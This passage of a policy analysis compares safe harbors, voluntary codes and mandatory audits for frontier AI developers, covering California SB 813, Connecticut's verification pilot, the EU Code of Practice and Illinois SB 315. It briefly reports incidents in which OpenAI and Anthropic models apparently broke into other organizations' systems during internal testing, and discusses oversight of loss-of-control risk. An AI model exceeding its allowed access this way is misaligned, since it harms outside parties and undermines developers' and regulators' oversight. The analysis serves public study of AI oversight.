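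Hadfield's version doesn't need a legal reward because it requires developers to buy oversight. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would likewise require the largest developers to hire independent verification organizations (IVOs). A voluntary system has to offer developers something in return for review, usually legal protection.

Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than developers do and can't update laws quickly enough. Private verifiers could change their tests every few months and compete to improve them. But verifiers may also compete to be cheap and lenient, since developers are their customers.

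### California's SB 813

The original version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, offered protection close to full immunity. The state attorney general would have designated private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. When Sen. Jerry McNerney introduced the bill, his office said the standards would be voluntary, but developers that met them could get legal protection.

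According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have been an affirmative defense against claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The committee's staff read the defense as covering both the developer of a certified product and anyone who used it. In their example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could recover nothing from the company or the developer.

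Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. It told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organizations likely to qualify. Fathom takes no money from corporations, including AI developers, but it still had an interest in the bill's success.

Trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed the shield. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, also opposed the bill, objecting to its vague terms and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. Their members include companies that the shield would have protected, so their opposition suggests that near-immunity wasn't enough for them to accept the rest of the bill.

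McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption that covered only developers. The committee then approved the bill by 10 votes to 0, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The change weakened the protection much more than the two legal terms suggest. A plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove that the developer was careless. Under the amendment, the plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption would therefore have helped developers mainly in cases where the plaintiff had almost no evidence of carelessness, and developers would probably have won many of those anyway. A presumption that the plaintiff could overcome only with unusually strong evidence would have protected developers far more.

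By the summer of 2026, SB 813 no longer included even the presumption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a bill about standards for AI auditors, with no liability shield. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. AI Frontiers reports that SB 813 failed, which is true only of the liability shield.

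The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for designating IVOs. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

This is the weakest protection in the table, and developers may have had most of it already. The Consumer Attorneys of California had told the Senate committee that a company could always argue in court that it met good safety standards. The law establishes that an audit is relevant, so the developer doesn't have to argue that point with the plaintiff's lawyers. It doesn't keep the auditor's findings from the plaintiff, so a report documenting a fault the developer failed to fix could still be used against it.

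### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut passed two versions of an IVO pilot in the same session, which has caused some confusion about its start date. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) describes the first, which would have begun in July 2027. The Senate amendment that added this pilot to the bill also removed a separate safe harbor program. A later bill, HB 5222, repealed the pilot and replaced it with a similar one, in section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). That section takes effect on October 1, 2027, and the pilot ends on March 31, 2031.

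The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. Each IVO must reassess a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use, and share data with the department. The department can suspend or remove an IVO if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and that harm reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods.

Under Connecticut's statute, a developer can introduce its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within the scope the state approved for that verification. The developer can't use it against the attorney general or a state agency. In private suits, the statute makes verification admissible but creates no presumption of reasonable care, so Connecticut also offers only the weakest grade of legal protection.

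A developer loses even this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. Read literally, these awkwardly drafted exceptions cancel the whole evidence rule, including the part that keeps verification out of state enforcement cases. The Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the bill gives a more sensible interpretation, that a reckless or dishonest developer can't use its verification at all.

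The pilot also departs from the IVO model Fathom describes, in which the state sets safety goals and IVOs check whether products meet them. Under section 47, each applicant instead proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with its own measurements and targets. The department can reject a weak proposal, but it has no state standard to judge proposals against. For example, an IVO could offer to verify only that a model doesn't encourage self-harm, which might be enough for a developer worried mainly about lawsuits over suicides.

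Section 47 sets no minimum for what a developer must show its IVO. It also concerns AI models, so an IVO could verify a released chatbot without examining the company's governance or the models it uses internally. A developer has little legal reason to volunteer either for review, because most plaintiffs will be people harmed by released products.

The reward is small for a company that operates nationwide. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages across the United States, spread evenly by population, and that verification cuts this by a tenth. Connecticut has about 1% of the population, so the developer would save about $50,000 a year there, while even the lightest audit in Brundage and colleagues' proposal costs about $300,000. In California, with nearly 12% of the population, the saving would be almost $600,000, nearly enough for two such audits. Verification could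 also help the developer persuade a jury in another state, but only under that state's ordinary rules of evidence.

Agreements between states could increase the reward. Connecticut's evaluation of the pilot, due by the end of 2028, must include recommendations on recognizing other states' programs where useful. Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs. If twenty large states accepted the same verification, a developer could spread the cost of one review over most of its legal exposure, as a cloud company does when it reuses its FedRAMP authorization.

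### Protection without outside review

Developers will have less interest in any of these programs if they can get similar protection without an external review. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing the model and how it is meant to behave, but it wouldn't need an outsider to check them.

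Connecticut has adopted a milder rule of this kind for discrimination claims. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, a court can consider evidence of anti-bias testing when someone claims that an automated hiring tool discriminated, but the law doesn't require an audit. The rule may well encourage testing, but companies can do it themselves. A legislature that wants external review has to reserve the protection for companies that accept such review, and give weaker protection or none to companies that only publish documents.

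### Evidence from environmental law

No developer has yet used certification from an independent verification organization (IVO) in court, so the best evidence comes from other industries. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered reduced penalties under its Audit Policy to companies that find, promptly report and correct their own violations. A company that meets all the conditions can avoid the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the offense, but the EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules.

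Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, examined which companies accepted this offer. They collected data on disclosures under the policy and statistically modeled how each facility's decision to disclose related to its recent dealings with regulators. Facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken one of several enforcement measures against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for those violations.

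The two findings are consistent because immunity is worth little to a company that expects nobody to discover the violation, and a recent inspection makes discovery seem more likely. The study didn't assign inspections at random, so some of the difference could reflect the kinds of facilities that regulators chose to inspect.

The comparison with AI is limited because reporting a known violation of a specific rule is a smaller step than letting outsiders search for unknown faults. Chemical plants also face detailed legal limits and inspections, while AI developers in most states face neither. If the EPA's experience is a guide, Connecticut's offer will attract fewer developers than the same offer would in a state that regularly investigated AI companies. Enforcement cases by Connecticut's attorney general might increase participation. Developers can't use verification as a defense in those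 cases, but an investigation can expose facts that private plaintiffs then use.

### Whether protection makes developers less careful

Lawsuits compensate victims and give companies a reason to prevent accidents. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff argued that a developer with immunity would do whatever certification required and then stop looking for dangers. Companies that use the model would have a reason not to investigate its faults, because knowing about a fault could turn an innocent mistake into intentional misconduct.

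One reply is that verifiers can demand more care than a court would. SB 813 originally required "heightened care" from certified developers but didn't define the term. Connecticut's exceptions address some of the remaining danger by withdrawing the benefit from developers that are reckless or ignore required corrections. Neither fully deals with a risk that the verifier never considered. A developer that discovers such a risk after certification needs its own reason to act, and the threat of a lawsuit is one of the main ones.

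Legal protection attracts developers most where they expect to pay the most damages, which is also where the threat of paying does the most to keep them careful. Where plaintiffs can seldom prove their case, lawsuits may deter developers very little, but protection from them is also worth very little, so it will hardly encourage review.

The exchange improves safety only if the review prevents more harm than the legal protection causes by making the developer less careful. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of causing a $500 million accident, and a good review would halve it to 2%. If the developer's reduced care adds one percentage point, the chance is 3%, and the expected harm falls from $20 million to $15 million. If it adds three points, the chance rises to 5%, and the public would have been safer without the program. In either case, victims of an accident may receive less compensation.

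One reason to start with weak protection is that it keeps most of the threat of liability. If a jury hears about a review only as one piece of evidence, it can ignore the review when the developer was plainly careless. But weak protection may persuade almost no developers to accept review. A legislature could strengthen it step by step, offering a presumption of reasonable care only for deep reviews that have been shown to find faults.

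### Who chooses and pays the verifier

The most common objection to IVOs is that developers would usually choose and pay them. A verifier that fails a large client may lose that client to a more lenient competitor. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff feared a race to the bottom like the one Dranove and Jin describe among vehicle inspectors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

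The strength of the legal protection also affects how rigorous a verifier the developer wants. If certification brings full immunity, a lax certificate protects the developer as well as a strict one, so the developer will prefer whichever is easier to get. If certification is only evidence, the plaintiff's lawyers can tell the jury that a review was superficial, which gives the developer some reason to hire a verifier with a reputation for rigor.

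California's new law addresses the most blatant form of the conflict by prohibiting an IVO's fee from depending on the result, though the IVO may charge the developer market rates. The IVO must also be free of the developer's control and have no operational or management dependence on it. A developer can still hire a different IVO the following year. Connecticut requires applicants to describe their policies for avoiding conflicts of interest but doesn't specify what those policies must contain.

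Assigning reviewers at random would remove the developer's choice of reviewer, and a field experiment suggests that this can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the system for a randomly chosen group of plants over two years. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid the auditors from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

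The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that random assignment would work alone. Checking an AI reviewer's work is also harder than repeating a measurement at a smokestack. With at most five IVOs in Connecticut, each perhaps covering different risks, only one may be qualified to examine a particular model. The state could still stop a developer from dismissing its IVO without good reason, or require it to change IVOs every few years.

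Pooled funding would keep developers from paying their reviewers directly, without requiring a large number of verifiers. Developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and the fund would pay the reviewers. Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, suggest either this or government funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. But if the developer still chooses the reviewer, a lenient reviewer will get more work and more money from the pool. Pooled funding therefore works best when someone other than the developer chooses the reviewer.

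A clearinghouse could do both jobs. Developers would apply to it for review, and it would select a qualified verifier, pay it from the pool and keep the reports. It could also compare verifiers' results and notice if one never failed a developer. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a similar arrangement for credit-rating agencies, because the companies that issued bonds were paying for the ratings. The commission never created the system. A clearinghouse would hold every developer's secrets in one place, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

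Lawmakers could instead let victims sue a verifier that carelessly certified a dangerous model. Under the first version of SB 813, the worst penalty a verifier faced was losing its designation. In a letter about a related California bill, the Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups argued that AI auditors should face legal and reputational consequences for negligence. The prospect of damages would discourage leniency, but it could also drive out small nonprofits that can't afford to defend a lawsuit, leaving the work to large accounting firms that know less about how models misbehave. Capping a verifier's liability in proportion to its fees might keep the nonprofits in the field while still penalizing carelessness. AI Frontiers prefers requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer assessing the risk has its own money at stake.

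## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a convenient way to show that they have met those duties. Developers that sign the Code agree, among other things, to let outsiders evaluate new models before release. The EU doesn't offer them protection from lawsuits in return. A developer that doesn't sign still has the same duties and must persuade the regulator in some other way that it has met them.

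### The AI Act and the Code

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning highly capable models that could do widespread harm in the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, which today's frontier models exceed. Article 55 requires the provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and apply to American companies that offer their models in the EU.

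Article 55 is short and leaves the details to the Code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on July 10, 2025. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The third chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is only for providers of models with systemic risk and sets out ten commitments. For example, a signatory must write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers a new model's risks acceptable.

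The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would get by proving compliance in other ways. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office planned to work closely with providers in the first year, especially those following the Code. The AI Act also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

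Signing the Code doesn't make a company immune from enforcement, and Samwald and colleagues state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing also doesn't protect a company from private lawsuits, a protection that supporters of US safe harbors want to offer.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show by other adequate means that it meets the same legal duties. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's, and warned that it might receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Refusing to sign may save the company little, because officials will still use the Code as their reference point.

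It is less clear whether a non-signatory needs outside evaluators. Article 55 doesn't mention them, and one of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages) refers to "internal or independent external testing". But the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes outside evaluators as a key part of assessing and reducing systemic risk under Article 55. A non-signatory that used none would have to convince the AI Office that its own tests were enough.

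### The external evaluation rule

Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model alongside the company's own staff, unless one of two exemptions applies. This testing is part of the full risk assessment that a signatory must carry out before it puts a model on the market, and again if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

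An evaluator is independent if it doesn't depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and can reach its own conclusions. The chapter doesn't forbid developers to pay evaluators, and it sets no limit on the share of an evaluator's income that can come from one developer. A nonprofit that earned 5% of its income from the developer would probably count as independent, while a small firm that earned 80% probably wouldn't. To qualify, evaluators also need expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models, good information security and an agreement to protect trade secrets.

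The developer must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. Where appropriate, access includes the model's written reasoning, some of its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators may also need relevant training data and earlier test results. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days suitable for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyze the evaluators' tests without their permission, so it can't easily train the model to pass them.

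This evaluation goes deeper than testing through a customer's interface. It is as long as an assessment at AAL-1, the lightest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues define, but it can include the partial access to model internals that they place at AAL-2. The rule covers only what a model can do and tends to do. It gives evaluators no right to interview staff or to check whether the company follows its own safety framework, which the company assesses itself.

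Another limitation is that the lighter tests signatories run during training don't have to meet the appendix's standards, so they don't require outsiders. A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before an outsider saw it.

### An imagined release

Suppose a signatory already sells Model A and plans to release Model B on September 1. The chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess. The company can skip outside evaluation for any risk on which Model B is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier model. To qualify, the company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. Model B must also score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk, and have no other known difference that makes it materially more dangerous. The scores below are invented,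 and a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

| Risk | Model B compared with Model A | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Scores 61, the same as Model A, with no new way to cause harm | Not needed |
| Harmful manipulation | Scores 48, down from 50, with no new way to cause harm | Not needed |
| Cyberattacks | Scores 58, up from 40 | Needed |
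| Loss of human control | Can work unsupervised for days, which Model A couldn't | Needed, unless the company can't find a qualified evaluator |

In early June the company publishes a call for evaluators and keeps it open for 20 business days. A qualified firm applies to test Model B's cyber abilities. The firm starts in July and finishes in early August, which leaves the company a few weeks to fix any problems the firm finds.

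No qualified evaluator applies to test for loss of control. The company can now use the second exemption, which covers developers that searched early, promptly notified the evaluators they identified, and still failed to appoint one. It may release Model B on September 1, but it must count the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If its own tests put the risk barely within its limit, it should add safeguards or wait.

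The company then sends the AI Office its Model Report, including its reasons for treating Model B as similarly safe on two of the risks and any report the cyber evaluators have made available. The chapter also requires a developer to justify a failed search for evaluators, but only "if no independent external evaluator was involved". Read literally, this might excuse the company from explaining why it found no evaluator for loss of control, since it did find one for cyber, though the AI Office could still ask for an explanation.

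### How far the exemptions reach

The first exemption does not require outsiders to have examined the earlier model. A developer can use as the earlier model any model that it put on the market before July 10, 2025, provided it knows the model well and has no reason to think the risks unacceptable. It can also use a later model that has been through the full assessment. Small changes could therefore add up without any outside testing. If each of five releases gained two points that the company dismissed as minor, the last would be ten points above the original.

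Competition limits this problem for flagship models, because a developer seldom launches one that is no more capable than the last. The exemption will probably matter more for smaller, cheaper versions of existing models, where skipping another outside evaluation is often reasonable.

The second exemption is easier to exploit because the developer influences whether its search for evaluators succeeds. It can offer a low fee or unattractive terms, and the chapter sets no minimum for either. Some good-faith searches will also fail because qualified evaluators are scarce.

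The AI Office can decide which evaluators are qualified, which would make it harder for a developer to claim that it couldn't find one. At a workshop on July 15, 2026, the office presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organizations. Its October report on the workshop gives only its current views. If the scores become public, a developer that says it found no qualified evaluator would have to explain why it couldn't hire any of the organizations with good scores.

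### Review after release and of security

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after release, unless the model is similarly safe. The evaluators get the most capable public version and the matching version with the fewest safeguards, including any written reasoning either version produces. The developer chooses the evaluators but must publish its criteria.

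These evaluators have better publication rights than most outside testers have negotiated. If they follow the developer's disclosure procedure and avoid certain abuses, such as misusing customers' data, the developer can't retaliate against them. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. When evaluators test a model before its release, however, confidentiality agreements can keep their findings from the public.

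The chapter's requirements for external review are weaker on security. It asks for regular independent reviews of a company's defenses only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company is the first to judge that, so a large developer with a good security team could keep the work in-house. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since thieves would gain little by stealing it.

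### The drafts and the developers' objections

The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The third contained a separate commitment to outside review, which covered independent assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations. The final version moved the duty to an appendix and limited it to model evaluations. The required review therefore does not cover a company's reasoning about how a model might cause harm or its decision to proceed.

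Industry had pushed for weaker requirements. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, complained that the third draft still contained burdensome external risk assessments. Developers also argued that the drafts went beyond the Act. On outside evaluation, the text gave them some support, because the recital treats internal and external testing as alternatives. The counterargument is that the Act requires state-of-the-art methods, and a developer that only checks its own work does not meet that standard. Both readings are defensible, and no court has ruled on the question.

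### Who signed

Most leading developers signed. The table compares their choices with the White House Accord of September 2026, which carries no penalties.

| Developer | Code's Safety and Security chapter | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Signed | Didn't sign |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Didn't sign | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Didn't sign |
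| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed this chapter only | Signed |

The French developer Mistral also signed the Code, but two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the European Commission's list of signatories. In April 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories besides xAI. By September, eight smaller signatories were no longer listed and one had joined, but no leading developer had left as enforcement began.

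Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He said it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act, and predicted that it would hold back frontier AI in Europe. He objected to the Code as a whole, and Meta has not refused all outside review. It joined METR's pilot the following winter.

xAI announced that it supported the safety chapter but considered the Code's other parts harmful to innovation and its copyright provisions an overreach. It must therefore show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties in another way. Google signed everything while warning that the rules could slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets.

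Amazon and Microsoft signed the Code but not the Accord, which didn't relieve them of any duty. This suggests that companies value a voluntary text more when it helps with a duty they can't avoid. Meta, however, accepted the Accord, a page of general promises, and rejected the Code, a detailed text that a regulator uses.

xAI's decision shows that external evaluation was not its main objection. Perhaps it found the duty cheap, or expected to use the exemptions. In either case, it accepted on paper in Europe a kind of review that it had not accepted from METR in the United States. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave up less by signing, because they were already inviting outside testers.

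### The AI Office's powers

The duties applied for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

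For any company with turnover above €500 million, the 3% fine is higher than the fixed amount. It would be $420 million at Anthropic's annual revenue rate of $14 billion, and about $12 billion for Google's parent company. Even a 1% chance of a $420 million fine has an expected cost of $4.2 million, about four times the $1 million starting price of an AAL-2 audit.

Losing the European market could cost a developer more than the maximum fine. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that officials could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If a developer with $14 billion in annual revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, a complete withdrawal would lose it as much revenue in about eight weeks as the maximum fine would take.

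The Commission can also examine a model itself, and can demand far more access than evaluators get under the Code. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, covers access to a model's weights, source code and the computers that run it. Officials may ask for all the access the company's own employees have, and more if they need it. They can also require the company to switch off the logs that would show it what they were testing. No leading developer is known to have agreed to this much in a voluntary review.

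The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this work. It must consider whether they share ownership, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. This protects independence but creates a practical difficulty, because the organizations with the most experience of frontier models gained it through agreements with developers. The Commission can still appoint experts with such contracts. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

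In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. If it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious harm, it can order temporary measures such as keeping a model off the market.

Later amendments have not removed these powers. The EU's Digital Omnibus amended the Act to simplify its rules and postpone some of them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, which examined the proposal before its adoption, found that the delays concerned "high-risk" AI systems and didn't directly affect enforcement against providers of general-purpose models. The final version took effect on July 27, 2026. According to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, it expanded the AI Office's role to include sole oversight of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose models.

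Staffing may limit the AI Office more than its legal powers do. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, judged the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. Evaluating one frontier model in depth could occupy a team for months, so the office will have to rely heavily on what companies tell it.

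### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers that the office expects companies to have already signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers before the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

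Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission's requests covered how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The requests also covered protection against theft and monitoring after release. The Commission sent these questions to some developers of the most advanced models, but Virkkunen didn't say which ones. A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request and then a fine.

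This gives a developer a reason to accept deeper review even if the public never learns the details. A developer that gave reviewers only two weeks and no internal documents would find that harder to justify to a regulator than to a journalist.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the summer's incidents as the first test of the new powers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their models' break-ins at other organizations, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies in November how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices.

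The incidents also exposed a legal weakness. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in coverage of the investigation argue that this exemption covers the companies' internal tests. The Code is broader and calls on signatories to manage risks throughout development. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has the least power over the stage at which the break-ins occurred, and a developer could refuse to answer its questions about that stage at little legal risk.

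In late November the Commission was still gathering information. Uuk describes an open letter in which Pour Demain, two other organizations and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check them. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which favors strict regulation, but the point about declarations is true of the Code's exemptions.

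### Whether the Code has led to more review

It is difficult to show that the Code caused any particular evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic used outside testers before the Code existed, so a 2026 system card (a developer's public safety report on a model) that mentions such testers may only describe a practice that predates the Code. Most of the evidence that could settle the question goes to the AI Office in the full Model Reports, which cover the choice of evaluators and the use of exemptions. Companies have to publish at most a summary of these reports.

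The Code's clearest effect would be a first outside evaluation at a company that had avoided them. xAI is the best candidate because it does not appear on METR's or Apollo Research's lists. It may have hired other evaluators or used an exemption, and the AI Office should know which.

The Code may have contributed to the embedded reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies signed agreements within three months of the Commission's first questions about evaluators' access. But Amodei's pledge, the summer's incidents and the Accord explain the timing at least as well, and the agreements go well beyond what the Code's Appendix 3.5 requires.

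The AI Office is now considering whether to expect more from signatories. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The topics include access to internal-only models, the grounds on which a developer may redact a report, and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators. Signatories have promised evaluations that are at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond what most companies already do. If the AI Office concludes that embedded evaluation meets this definition for some risks, the Office could begin to expect it from signatories without amending the Code.

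## Laws that require audits, and why some developers support them

A legislature can require external review of every large developer and fine any that refuses. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, although it will apply to them.

### How a mandate changes the choice

A fine raises *R*, the expected cost of refusing, but a mandate also changes other parts of the inequality. In the earlier invented example, a full review brought the developer $26 million in benefits and cost it $36 million. The benefits included $2 million for the chance of avoiding a law, which the developer loses once a law is in force. But an annual audit doesn't have to come just before a release, so the $12 million cost of delay can disappear. Benefits and costs are then equal at $24 million, and even a small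 fine is enough to make the developer comply.

A $1 million fine would hardly affect the riskier developer's decision in the same example, because it would still be $24 million short. But openly breaking a safety law could cost the developer more than the fine, because customers would notice and a jury might hear about it.

A mandate can also encourage review before it takes effect. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit while audits are still optional. Suppose a company is breaking its own rules in ten places. If a confidential trial audit finds seven of them and the company fixes those, the first public report will describe at most three. The company might still decline the trial audit, because a plaintiff could later obtain its findings.

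### Illinois SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Its main duties apply to a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. That should include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It should also include xAI, because the revenue of its owner, SpaceX, counts toward the threshold. A company that trained powerful models but sold very little, as Safe Superintelligence might, would not have these duties.

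From January 1, 2028, each covered developer must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally.

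The duty to hire an auditor every year starts on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties under the law's main section. These include following the framework, publishing a report with each new model, and regularly sending the state a summary of any assessments of risk from internal use. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the rules have the power to enforce them.

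The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the next year, so the auditor still has the conflict of interest that worries critics of IVOs.

The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on site and can restrict note-taking. The text doesn't mention staff interviews or model tests, so an auditor that wanted either would have to argue that the audit required it.

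Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, but the law gives them no clear right to see the removed material.

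A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. Anthropic, at its reported revenue rate of $14 billion a year, takes in $3 million about every two hours.

The law sets a date for hiring an auditor but none for finishing the audit, so a company that hires an auditor late in 2028 might not publish a report until 2029.

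### The incentive to promise less

The auditor mostly checks whether a developer follows rules it wrote itself. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for most of them, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a strict one.

Suppose one developer promises 20 days of outside testing for every new model. It releases five models in a year and has four of them tested as promised. Its auditor must report a deviation, and the state can seek a penalty. A second developer promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate". It considers testing for each of its five models but does none. Its auditor finds nothing wrong, although the first developer's models went through far more testing.

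A developer with a strict framework can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Journalists and safety researchers would probably notice if a well-known company dropped a specific promise, but they would have less to report if a company had never made one. The law may therefore do more to preserve existing promises than to encourage new ones.

An audit of this kind can still catch a company that ignores its own rules, which outsiders would otherwise have little chance of discovering. It is also more practical than judging whether a model is safe, because the auditor can check against the thresholds that the law requires every covered developer to describe in writing.

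### The audit that New York dropped

As introduced in 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contained a similar requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Lawmakers later removed it, but some descriptions of the act still mention audits because the original bill did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the amended New York law as S.8828 and treats the mandatory audit as an Illinois addition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* likewise finds no equivalent in New York or California law.

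The three states otherwise use much the same template. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes New York's amended law as mainly requiring developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. A company that misdescribes its practices there can still get into trouble, but no outsider routinely checks the description.

### The federal bills

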